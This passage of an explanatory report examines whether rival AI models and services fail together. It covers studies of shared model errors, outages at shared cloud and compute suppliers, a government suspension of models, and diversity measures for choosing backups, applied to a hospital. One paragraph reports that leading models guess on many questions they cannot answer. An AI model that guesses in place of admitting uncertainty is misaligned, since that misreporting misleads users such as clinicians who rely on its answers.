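Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But people and models were both moving towards the actual outcomes, and after Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so people may have been influenced a little. Metaculus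 forecasters are also unusually accurate, with much smaller errors than the models, and may be less inclined than most people to trust a chatbot.

Across five subject areas, people's biases before ChatGPT resembled the models' biases (correlation 0.87), but their later biases did not (−0.28). Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. That is plausible, but with only five data points, neither correlation is statistically significant.

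### The 67-model study

TeckNexus' *Model Redundancy Doesn't Mean Safety* reported that a study of 67 leading models found they increasingly fail together. The article doesn't name the study, but its description matches *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which tested 67 models from 21 providers to measure how much a buyer could gain by combining them.

The paper's main measure is β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one model's answer, by vote or any other rule, can't be right more often than 1 − β. In the first version, from June 2026, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths questions, so β was 5.2%. That was more than twice the value predicted from the models' pairwise correlations, which looked like evidence of an industry-wide blind spot.

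*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), a page that accompanies the paper, reported in September that the blind spot did not exist, because all 17 failures were evaluation errors. One answer had been cut off, and the other 16 were graded wrongly, for example because the reference answer was "x=5" or "864 inches²" and no model's response could match it. After the corrections, every maths question had a correct answer from at least one model, and the best model's score rose from 83.6% to 98.8%. Even a perfect rule for choosing among the 67 models could then add only 1.2 points.

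Other results changed too. The June paper had removed the answer options from 79 science questions and found 10 that every model got wrong. Most of these made no sense without their options, and on each of 54 well-posed questions, at least one model was right. The only remaining question that every model got wrong was one of 124 on a general knowledge test, and reviewers thought it was ambiguous. TeckNexus' article repeats the original finding.

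The corrected result is good news, but it is weaker evidence that models can back each other up than it seems. If 52 models guessed at random on a four-option question, the chance that all would be wrong is 0.75⁵², or about one in three million, so multiple-choice tests almost never contain a question that every model gets wrong. And a hospital with two models gains nothing from knowing that one of 65 others would have been right. It would also have to know which model to trust for each patient, which is the main obstacle to combining models, according to the September page.

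The paper still correctly proves that the agreement between pairs of models doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. For example, two groups of three models might answer the same four questions. In the first group, a different pair of models gets each of the first three questions wrong, and no model gets the fourth wrong. In the second group, all three models get the first question wrong, and a different model gets each of the other three wrong. In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, but only the second group has a question that all three models get wrong.

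### Models that behave differently

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, found more variety than Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation would suggest. It tested 50 models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all decided against the same person. Changing the prompt also varied a single model's answers somewhat. The two results are compatible because each simulated firm was set to reject three-quarters of applicants, so many people were bound to be rejected by every firm if the firms' rankings were even moderately alike.

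Models also differ in how they behave when they can't answer a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in autumn 2026 that leading models guessed on anything from 4% to 59% of the questions they could not answer correctly. Models could differ this much even if they failed on the same questions. Suppose the same 100 questions are too hard for two models, and one guesses on 59 of them while the other guesses on 4 and answers "I don't know" to the rest. For at least 55 of the first model's 59 wrong answers, the second would warn the hospital that something might be wrong, but it could not supply the right answer.

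Two models can have different error rates and still make the same mistakes. Suppose a hospital's main model is wrong for 2% of patients and its backup is wrong for 10%, including every patient the main model gets wrong. The backup then fails every time the hospital needs it.

A buyer should not choose a group of models by accuracy alone. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a group's error rate can stop falling as more correlated models are added. In tests that included medical questions, its method of choosing a group consistently did better than choosing the most accurate models.

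### Where shared errors come from

If models fail together because they learned from the same data, a model trained on other data could help. If they fail because the question is hard, it may not, and if the answer key is wrong, nothing needs fixing except the key. The possible causes would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Faulty questions | The shared errors vanish when someone corrects the test |
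| Hard questions | Models of every origin fail on the same questions |
| Shared training data | Models agree more when researchers give them more of the same data and change nothing else |
| Similar training methods | Models agree more after the same kind of training, even on different data |
| Training on other models' output | A model's errors become more like those of the model that wrote its training text |

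Grading faults explain 16 of the 17 maths questions that at first seemed to defeat all 67 models. They can also make good models look more alike than poor ones. When the answer key is wrong, two accurate models both choose the answer that is really right, and the test counts this as the same mistake. Suppose 2% of the keys on a four-option test are wrong, and two models err independently and choose at random when they err:

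| Share of questions each model really gets right | Same answer when the test marks both wrong |
|---|---|
| 60% | 35% |
| 78% | 44% |
| 95% | 87% |

With a perfect answer key, the figure would be 33% in every row. Kim and colleagues found that agreement rose with accuracy, and bad keys could explain part of that rise. Bad keys are less likely to explain Goel and colleagues' results, because even the large Llama model scored only 51% on one of their two tests. But they are a serious problem for anyone who measures shared errors in today's best models, which make few real mistakes on many tests. OpenAI audited the coding test SWE-Bench Pro for flawed tasks after leading models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

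The best evidence on training data comes from *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), because it varied the data instead of comparing finished products. Systems that shared more training data reliably gave more uniform outcomes to the same individuals. Results were mixed for systems built on the same base model. The systems were much simpler than today's chatbots, but nobody can run this experiment on commercial models without the companies' help. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of models coming from the same company, but this effect could be due to data or methods, because a company's models usually share both.

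Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose faster with accuracy among models with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of requests and good responses. For instance, the similarity (κ) between the Falcon and Llama models they compared was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. They think developers may have used similar sets of examples, in which case the cause would again be data rather than the training method.

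Goel and colleagues also compared Falcon models with two architectures, the usual transformer and a newer design called Mamba. Before instruction tuning, the two resembled each other more than either resembled other companies' models, and the researchers concluded that architecture matters less than data and tuning. After tuning, however, the Falcon transformer was more like other companies' transformers than like Falcon's Mamba model. So architecture seems to have some effect, but with so few models it's hard to say how much.

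Training on other models' output is another plausible cause of shared errors, but none of these studies isolates its effect. Models tuned on similar instruction examples would look much the same to an outsider, whether the examples came from people or from another model. Researchers could test for the effect by training copies of one base model on text from different models and checking whether each copy's errors become more like those of the model that produced its text.

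### Training models that err apart

A developer could also try to make models fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether this is possible with only one set of training data. The goal is to produce several programs that are each accurate and that seldom all get the same person wrong. The proofs cover programs that learn to give yes-or-no answers, a simpler task than a language model's.

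Whether different models make the same mistakes depends on why they fail. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a developer trains every model on the same 1,000 patient records. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of the records shows the condition, in which case all the models may miss it, however many there are. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems of this kind, the developer can reduce the chance of a joint failure below γ only by using more data, by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

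Other failures come from chance in training. Many training methods use random numbers, for example to set a model's starting values, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. If most runs would produce a model that is right about a particular patient, the models from several new runs are unlikely to all be wrong about that patient.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for methods that are nearly replicable. That means that if the developer keeps the random numbers fixed and draws a new set of data, the answer for any given patient stays the same with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the chance that one run gets a particular patient wrong, and assume that q is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets, the chance that k runs all get the patient wrong is at most

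(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the bound is 0.2ᵏ, or 0.8% for three runs. Replicability helps here because it means that the answer depends mostly on the random numbers and little on the data, so fresh random numbers can produce a different answer.

However, the amount of data this method needs grows roughly as 1/ρ² or faster, which is a factor of 10,000 when ρ is 1%. Three programs trained on separate data sets would need only three times as much data as one, and would all be wrong with probability 0.05³, or about 0.01%. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate data unless the developer needs replicability for another reason.

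Splitting the training data between two programs can be worthwhile even when the total amount of data is fixed. If some rule available to the program solves the problem perfectly, it follows from an earlier result that two programs trained on separate halves can fail together less often than one program trained on all the data fails alone. Each of the two may be less accurate than the single program, so this approach suits a hospital that treats a patient as an emergency when either program flags one, and can handle the extra false alarms.

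If language models behave similarly, using models from two companies can't protect a hospital from errors caused by gaps in the public text both were trained on. For patients with a rare condition, a useful backup would be a model trained on different records.

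## What rival AI services share beneath the model

A backup model trained on different records doesn't help a hospital when the same fault stops both models. Manufacturers like to have a second source for parts, a supplier that can deliver when the first one can't. A second AI vendor offers the same protection only if it can keep running when the first vendor's cloud, network or power fails, and customers can seldom check whether it can.

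### Rivals that supply each other

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing from several companies that sell their own AI products. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) relays Anthropic's list of recent agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* adds Microsoft to the list.

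| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | Supplier's own AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity | Ergo |
| Google, with the chip company Broadcom | 5 gigawatts of Google's chips | Gemini |
| SpaceX | All of the Colossus 1 data centre and some of Colossus 2 | Grok |
| Microsoft | Cloud infrastructure | Copilot |

A hospital that keeps Gemini or Grok as a backup for Claude may therefore depend on the same company for both. ChatGPT also shares cloud providers with Claude. OpenAI has long rented computing capacity from Microsoft, and in November 2025 it announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

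Two services can share a supplier without sharing any machines, because cloud companies spread their equipment over many regions. But outsiders can't easily find out which machines a service uses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that Anthropic's two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' financial filings only as part of bigger totals.

Anthropic chose to have several suppliers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than smaller AI companies have. Having several suppliers does protect against a total failure, but it also makes small failures more frequent. Suppose a company splits its traffic equally among four suppliers, each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all four are almost never down together, but at least one is down 3.9% of the time.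 Unless the others have spare capacity, some customers get errors whenever a supplier is down.

Chips and power are the lowest layers. *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* (Ji) reports that Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also uses Google's chips, and Forkast reports a deal for 2 gigawatts of AMD's. Sharing a chipmaker is a limited risk, because installed chips keep working when their maker is in trouble. It matters if the chips have a design flaw or if everyone wants more of them at once. Power can fail much faster, and an outage can stop everything in a building, no matter who rents it.

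### How one supplier's fault spreads

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare runs a content-delivery network, a worldwide set of servers that carries traffic between websites and their users and blocks attacks. Its software crashed when a file used to recognise automated visitors grew past a size limit. The AI models may have been working, but these users could not reach them. A hospital that used one of these websites as a backup for the other could have lost both.

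Two large clouds had failed the month before. On 20 October, a software error erased the address of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in one region. Programs could no longer find the database, and many services built on Amazon's cloud went down, including the AI search engine Perplexity. Nine days later, Microsoft's content-delivery service, Azure Front Door, failed. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), users of AI services quickly noticed both failures.

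On 23 July 2026, a network maintenance error at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services (OpenAI, 2026). The provider had planned routine work on part of its network, but its maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to other devices and removed routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. Requests between OpenAI's services began to fail at 7:44 a.m. California time, and about an hour later engineers started moving traffic elsewhere. The provider had reversed the change by about 11:26 a.m. Its automatic protection against attacks then switched on in more regions and dropped traffic there too, so the services did not fully recover until 2:26 p.m.

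The attack protection is an example of Sagan's first problem with redundancy, in which a safeguard itself causes a failure. OpenAI now plans to spread important services over more regions and to practise for the loss of a region. OpenAI's account did not name the provider, so a hospital that read it still wouldn't know whether its second AI vendor used the same provider.

One company's products tend to share a login system. In another incident OpenAI describes, a faulty update stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, which disrupted logins for ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API (the connection that customers' own programs use). The API is therefore a poor backup for ChatGPT. A hospital can create the same weakness if its staff sign in to two rival services through one hospital account system.

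### The morning of 3 September 2026

The order of events on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble, is fairly clear. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California, and come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported by Xinhua, CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

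| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:23 | Several Claude models begin to return errors |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps and for customers' programs |
| 14:43 | A routing error begins to cut some users off from ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 16:16 | Anthropic's outage ends |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marks its incident as resolved |
| About 17:00 | Grok recovers |

OpenAI's routing error lasted 34 minutes, but its status page recorded problems for nearly two hours. Customers noticed the failures in a different order from the one in which they began. Duke University OIT's *AI* (2026), a log kept by the university's IT office, listed the OpenAI outage first and added Claude only at 15:29, two hours after Claude's first errors. Some people also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google's service history lists no Gemini incident that day.

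The outages could have had a shared cause in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre there and apologised to its unnamed "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents capacity in Memphis, so it may have been one of them, and Claude's trouble began within seven minutes of Grok's. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) says that Anthropic's capacity at Colossus 1 is for answering users as well as training, so losing it could have affected customers directly.

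Whether one fault could have stopped both Claude and Grok depends partly on where it occurred. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres and couldn't make it work for Grok. A fault inside Colossus 1 might therefore have stopped Claude without affecting Grok. A fault in Colossus 2, where Anthropic also rents capacity, or in something that both buildings depend on, could more easily have stopped both services. Anthropic would only say that it had an "infrastructure issue", but it could settle the question by naming the data centre.

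Memphis is less likely to explain ChatGPT's failure, which came more than an hour later. Some people on X suggested that users who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. Something like this happened in June 2024, when a surge of requests during a ChatGPT outage put Perplexity over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, but that doesn't rule out an overload, since heavy traffic can expose an error that was harmless before. OpenAI's records would show whether requests rose sharply between 13:23 and 14:43, and whether the error was already there.

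Routing errors also happen without a rival's involvement. OpenAI caused another outage, which lasted about 40 minutes, by changing a setting that sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity. If a similar change during normal traffic caused the error of 3 September, ChatGPT's part in that morning's events was a coincidence.

If Claude and Grok are down for three hours, and ChatGPT has one two-hour outage a week at a random time, the chance that the two outages overlap is about 3%. ChatGPT's outage would have to start less than two hours before the other one or at any point during it, which is a window of five hours out of 168. A coincidence like this is unlikely on any particular morning, but with enough outages one will eventually happen.

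On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is probably a fault in Memphis that affected Claude and Grok, plus a separate fault at OpenAI. But nobody has shown that even the Claude and Grok outages shared a cause. CircleID notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare reported no major incidents at the time, which makes a failure in a big shared network less likely.

Customers switching among the three services that morning had the same problem whatever the cause, but the cause affects what a hospital should do next. If the cause was in Memphis, the hospital should avoid pairing Claude with Grok. If users overloaded ChatGPT by moving to it, the hospital needs reserved capacity at its backup. If the failures coincided by chance, it could reasonably change nothing.

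### Counting bad days

The more often services are disrupted, the more often their disruptions will coincide by chance. Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, analysed 471 days of US reports, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, the total rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Of those 51, Claude had 39, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two, as Advanced Television reports.

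Claude's total partly reflects its growth. Ookla compared Claude's bad days with its median day, but Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so roughly 195 of the 471 days were close to zero. If those days were all lower than the later ones, the median (the 236th-lowest day) was only about the 41st-lowest of the 276 days after Claude became popular, which made it an unusually quiet day for that period.

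Suppose a growing service has a median of 100 reports a day but now gets 600 on a normal day. A problem that doubles this to 1,200 counts as a high-signal day. For an older service that steadily gets 2,000 reports a day, the same doubling produces 4,000, well below its threshold of 20,000. ChatGPT had only two high-signal days in early 2026, yet it had four of the five days with the most reports in the whole period, including one with about 68,000.

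User reports also don't always match outages. People can blame an AI service when their home connection fails, or report the wrong company, as may have happened with the unconfirmed Gemini trouble of 3 September. A short failure in the middle of the night may produce hardly any reports. Still, growth in the number of users probably doesn't explain the whole increase in high-signal days. Excluding Claude, high-signal days for the other three services rose from at most six to 12.

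The totals don't show how often two services had high-signal days together, which is what a hospital would most like to know. Some overlap is likely even if nothing connects the services. Claude had high-signal days on 39 of the quarter's 90 days. If the other three services' 12 high-signal days fell at random, about five would coincide with Claude's. ChatGPT, which had two, would have a 68% chance of sharing at least one with Claude. The actual overlap would suggest a shared cause only if it were clearly higher than expected by chance and the failures also overlapped by the hour.

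### When a supplier or a government withdraws

Suppliers can also stop a service on purpose. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Willison also reports that Elon Musk has written that SpaceX reserves the right to take the capacity back, depending on what Anthropic's AI does. A hospital using Claude has no say in such a decision and might not hear of it until the service slowed down.

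Losing SpaceX would hurt Anthropic less than if SpaceX were its only supplier of computing. By October 2026, Anthropic had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But contracts for future data centres provide no capacity today, and Anthropic would be looking for a replacement while its rivals were also trying to buy more.

A government can withdraw a model everywhere at once. In mid-June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all customers worldwide from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the department had national security concerns and that the suspension lasted almost three weeks. That is nearly 500 hours, more than five times the yearly downtime of a model that is unavailable 1% of the time.

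Running copies of Fable 5 in several clouds would not have helped, because the order applied to the model wherever it ran. A customer who had already tested one of Anthropic's older models could presumably have switched to it, since the order covered only the newest two. Another company's model would also have worked. But OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are American too, so a broader order could reach all of a hospital's AI vendors on the same day, even if they shared no equipment.

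The suspension became an argument for customers to control their own AI. At a festival in Toronto in September, Michael Pelosi of the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an organisation should be the only one with access to the "off switch" to its AI. Cohere competes with Anthropic and benefits if customers worry about depending on Anthropic. But the risk he described is real, and using a second American vendor only partly removes it.

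### A model on the hospital's own machines

An open-weight model that runs on the hospital's own servers avoids many of these shared layers. It needs no vendor account, outside cloud or content-delivery network, and staff can use it when the hospital's internet connection is down. No supplier can withdraw it, though a government could still forbid its use or stop the release of later versions.

The hospital has to accept a somewhat weaker model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He used general benchmark scores, so the gap could be larger or smaller in triage. A hospital that takes half a year to test a new model on its own patients is probably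 using one more than six months old. The gap would be wider if the hospital couldn't afford hardware for the best open-weight models and had to run a smaller one.

A hospital may also run its servers less reliably than a large cloud company does, but they can still be the better backup. If two cloud models are each down 1% of the time, and shared suppliers make the second fail for 10% of the time that the first is down, both are unavailable for about 8.8 hours a year. If the backup is instead a hospital server that is down 5% of the time but fails independently of the cloud, it and the first model are both down for only about 4.4 hours a year.

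A local model is not fully independent of the main one, because both need the hospital's electricity, its internal network and the software that connects them to patient records. The local server may well use Nvidia chips, as Colossus 1 does. If the hospital rents a cloud server for its open-weight model instead of buying one, it can still keep the version it tested, but it again depends on a cloud company, possibly the same one that runs its main model.

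## Measuring diversity: variety, balance and disparity

A hospital with three AI suppliers can still lose all or nearly all of its AI services through one failure if one supplier handles nearly all the work or all three run in the same data centre. Counting suppliers would miss both problems. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) proposed a measure that accounts for both. Stirling looked for what ecologists, economists and energy planners have in common when they call something diverse.

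Diversity has three properties. Variety is the number of kinds in a system, balance is how evenly the system is spread across them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Increasing any one of these makes the system more diverse if the other two stay the same, but none is enough alone to make it diverse.

Variety alone is misleading because the kinds may be nearly the same. Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a slightly smaller group that includes insects, reptiles and mammals. The count also depends on who draws up the list, since "renewable energy" can be one item or several, such as wind, solar and hydro. Balance has the same weakness, because calculating shares requires first deciding what counts as a separate kind. Disparity alone ignores how much of each kind there is. Stirling points out that an electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one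 of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than one that gets equal shares from three more similar sources.

### Stirling's index

Let pᵢ be the share of option i, and let dᵢⱼ be the distance between options i and j, here from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Stirling's index is

Δ = Σ dᵢⱼᵅ (pᵢpⱼ)ᵝ, summed over all pairs of different options.

The exponents α and β control how much the distances and the shares matter, respectively. Setting either exponent to 0 turns its term into 1, which removes that term from the calculation.

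Suppose a hospital gives 50% of its AI work to supplier A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The underlying systems of A and B are nearly the same, so the distance between them is 0.1, while the distance from C to each of them is 1.

| α | β | Properties included | A–B, A–C and B–C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Variety | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Variety and balance | 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 | 0.31 |
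| 1 | 0 | Variety and disparity | 0.1 + 1 + 1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1 | All three | 0.015 + 0.10 + 0.06 | 0.175 |

Stirling counts each pair once. Other researchers often count A–B and B–A separately, which doubles the two results that use shares, to 0.62 and 0.35. The doubled figures are easier to interpret. For two of the hospital's requests picked at random, there is a 62% chance that different suppliers handled them, and the average distance between their suppliers is 0.35.

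0.62 is also 1 minus the Simpson index, the sum of the squared shares (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38). *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* notes that this sum is also the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which American competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The authorities write the shares as percentages, so a market divided like the hospital's work would score 3,800 out of 10,000.

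The concentration index treats A and B as completely separate. That makes sense for a competition authority, because two companies can compete on price even if they rent the same data centre. The index is less useful to a hospital worried about outages, because a failure at that data centre could affect both companies at once.

The figure of 0.35, which includes the distances, is called Rao's quadratic entropy. The statistician C. R. Rao derived this measure in 1982, and Stirling learned of this only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

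Including distances also prevents extra brand names from making the hospital's mix of models look more diverse. If A sold its model under two names with 25% each, the sum of squared shares would fall from 0.38 to 0.255, and the hospital would seem better protected. Rao's measure wouldn't change, because the distance between the two names would be 0.

### Effective numbers

It's hard to say whether a diversity score of 0.35 is good or bad. Ecologists therefore often convert such scores into an effective number, which is the number of equally used, completely different options that would give the same score. With n equal suppliers, the sum of the squared shares is n × (1/n)² = 1/n, so the effective number is 1 divided by that sum. If we ignore the similarity between A and B, the hospital's effective number is 1/0.38, or 2.63 suppliers.

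Effective numbers also make changes easier to compare. The effective number doubles when going from two equal suppliers to four, and again when going from ten to twenty. The original score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the first case but only from 0.90 to 0.95 in the second.

In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold extended effective numbers to options that resemble one another. They give each pair a similarity zᵢⱼ between 0 and 1, which in this example is 1 − dᵢⱼ. Each option has a similarity of 1 to itself. Their measure is

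D = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Σⱼ zᵢⱼpⱼ)^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)).

When q = 2, D simplifies to 1/Σ zᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ. The sum is 1 minus Rao's measure, so the hospital's D is 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54. Its three suppliers are about as diverse as one and a half equally used, completely different suppliers.

The number q is another choice, and it controls how far the measure emphasises common kinds over rare ones (Leinster, *Entropy and Diversity*, 2020). The formula is undefined at q = 1, so mathematicians use the value it approaches there.

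| q | Effective suppliers, ignoring similarity | Effective suppliers, including similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.54 |

*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) also uses this measure to assess the range of places in AI-generated images, though it wrongly states that ignoring similarity gives a lower value.

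For backups, it makes sense to define the similarity of two suppliers as the probability that one is down when the other is. If all the suppliers are down equally often, then when a request fails because its supplier is down, the share of the hospital's AI work that is down at that moment is, on average, 1 divided by the effective number. With 1.54 effective suppliers, that is 65% of the work, compared with 38% if the suppliers never failed together.

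Equal shares don't always give the highest score when some options are closer together than others, although Stirling lists it as a requirement that they should, for a given variety and disparity. The hospital would have 1.88 effective suppliers if it gave each supplier a third of its work, but 2.05 if it gave half to C and a quarter each to A and B, because C differs from the other two.

Calculating shares from the calls each supplier handles in normal times leaves out backups. If a hospital uses one model and keeps a fully tested spare from another company, the spare has a share of zero and the effective number is 1. It would be better to use each supplier's share of the capacity the hospital could draw on.

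### Who chooses the distances?

The main objection to all these measures is that somebody has to decide which differences count and how much. In an illustration for British electricity, Stirling rates 29 options on 20 attributes and gives one attribute, being centralised, twice the weight of another, burning fossil fuel. The mathematics doesn't require those weights, and reversing them would produce different distances between the options.

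*Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) describes several ways to measure how similar two species are, including by their genes, their place in a taxonomy, and how long they shared ancestors before they diverged. AI suppliers, too, could be similar in their data centres, training data, owners or mistakes.

Researchers also disagree about how to combine the properties. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) objects that Stirling's index leaves open how to combine variety and balance. He proposes measuring variety, balance and disparity separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Separate scores show where two sets of suppliers differ, but a buyer choosing between a set with more variety and one with more disparity still has to decide how much weight to give each property.

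Stirling accepts that no single index can be definitive, but he argues that anyone who calls a system diverse has already made the kinds of choices an index requires, usually without mentioning them. A formula makes these choices explicit, so other people can change them and see whether the conclusion changes.

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two backups for its main model and rates how far each is from that model:

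| Backup | Distance for outages | Distance for medical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's model in the same data centre | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| A model from the same family on the hospital's own server | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If outages have weight w and mistakes have weight 1 − w, the rival's model is at a distance of 0.6 − 0.5w and the model on the hospital's server is at 0.2 + 0.7w. The distances are equal when w is one third, and the model on the hospital's server is farther away when w is larger. A manager who gives outages a weight of 50% and one who gives them 80% should therefore both choose that model, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

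A test like this can also show that the distances hardly matter. *Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications?* examined 419 American patents for one type of solar cell. The patents' diversity rose and fell over the years in much the same pattern even when every distance was set to 1.

This reply is good but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a test covers only the choices somebody thinks to vary. Stirling himself warns that people appeal to diversity to promote options that are otherwise weak. The seller of a poor triage model could suggest attributes that make the model look unusual.

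Poor performance should count against an option however different it is, so Stirling adds performance to the calculation. The total value of a set of options is their average performance plus δ times the diversity index, where δ is how much the buyer values diversity. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and a completely different one 85%. If the weaker model handles a share x of the work, the total value is

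0.95 − 0.1x + δx(1 − x),

which is highest at x = 0.5 − 0.05/δ. With δ = 0.2, the weaker model should get a quarter of the work. With δ at 0.1 or below, it should get none.

Choosing δ requires judgement, but the distances can be tested. If they are useful for choosing backups, models that are farther apart should fail together less often.

### Similarity of meaning

One way to compare two models is to ask them the same questions and see how similar their answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues did this for more than 70 language models in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They gave each model 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each.

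Jiang and colleagues compared the answers by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues describe in most detail, the average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining several models may therefore add less diversity than people expect.

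Much of the similarity in these figures comes from answering the same question. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection, the reference point for these figures, scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but those answers are mostly about different topics. Jiang and colleagues' paper now describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

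Some convergence remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as Schaeffer and colleagues' pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. The effective number of metaphors (q = 1) was 6.2 across all answers, including those that listed several metaphors, and 1.86 among the 617 answers that gave only one.

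People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has a usable set of human answers, so neither shows whether people would have given more varied ones.

Whether two models' ordinary writing is similar in meaning may matter little to a hospital. The models could describe time in the same way and still disagree about a patient with chest pain, or write very differently and both send that patient home.

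### Compressing the answers

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to find a distance that does predict joint failure. They wanted to compare the processes that produce the answers, but outsiders can't inspect those processes in commercial models, so they used file compression to look for traces of them in the text.

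A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts share patterns, the program can compress them better together than separately. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of x followed by y. The compression distance is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. Their distance is (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they shared no patterns, they would take 900 bytes together and the distance would be 1.

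This distance depends on which characters the models use and how often, as well as on the order of those characters. To separate the two, Tieman and Markou randomly shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times. They used the shuffled text to calculate the expected distance between each pair of models, then subtracted it from the real distance. The remainder was the part of the distance that comes from the order of the text.

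They applied this to about 190,000 answers that 38 models gave to the 100 requests from the Artificial Hivemind study, which produced distances for 703 pairs of models. They then compared these distances with the models' mistakes on ten separate tests, including mathematics and science questions. Each model answered every question five times.

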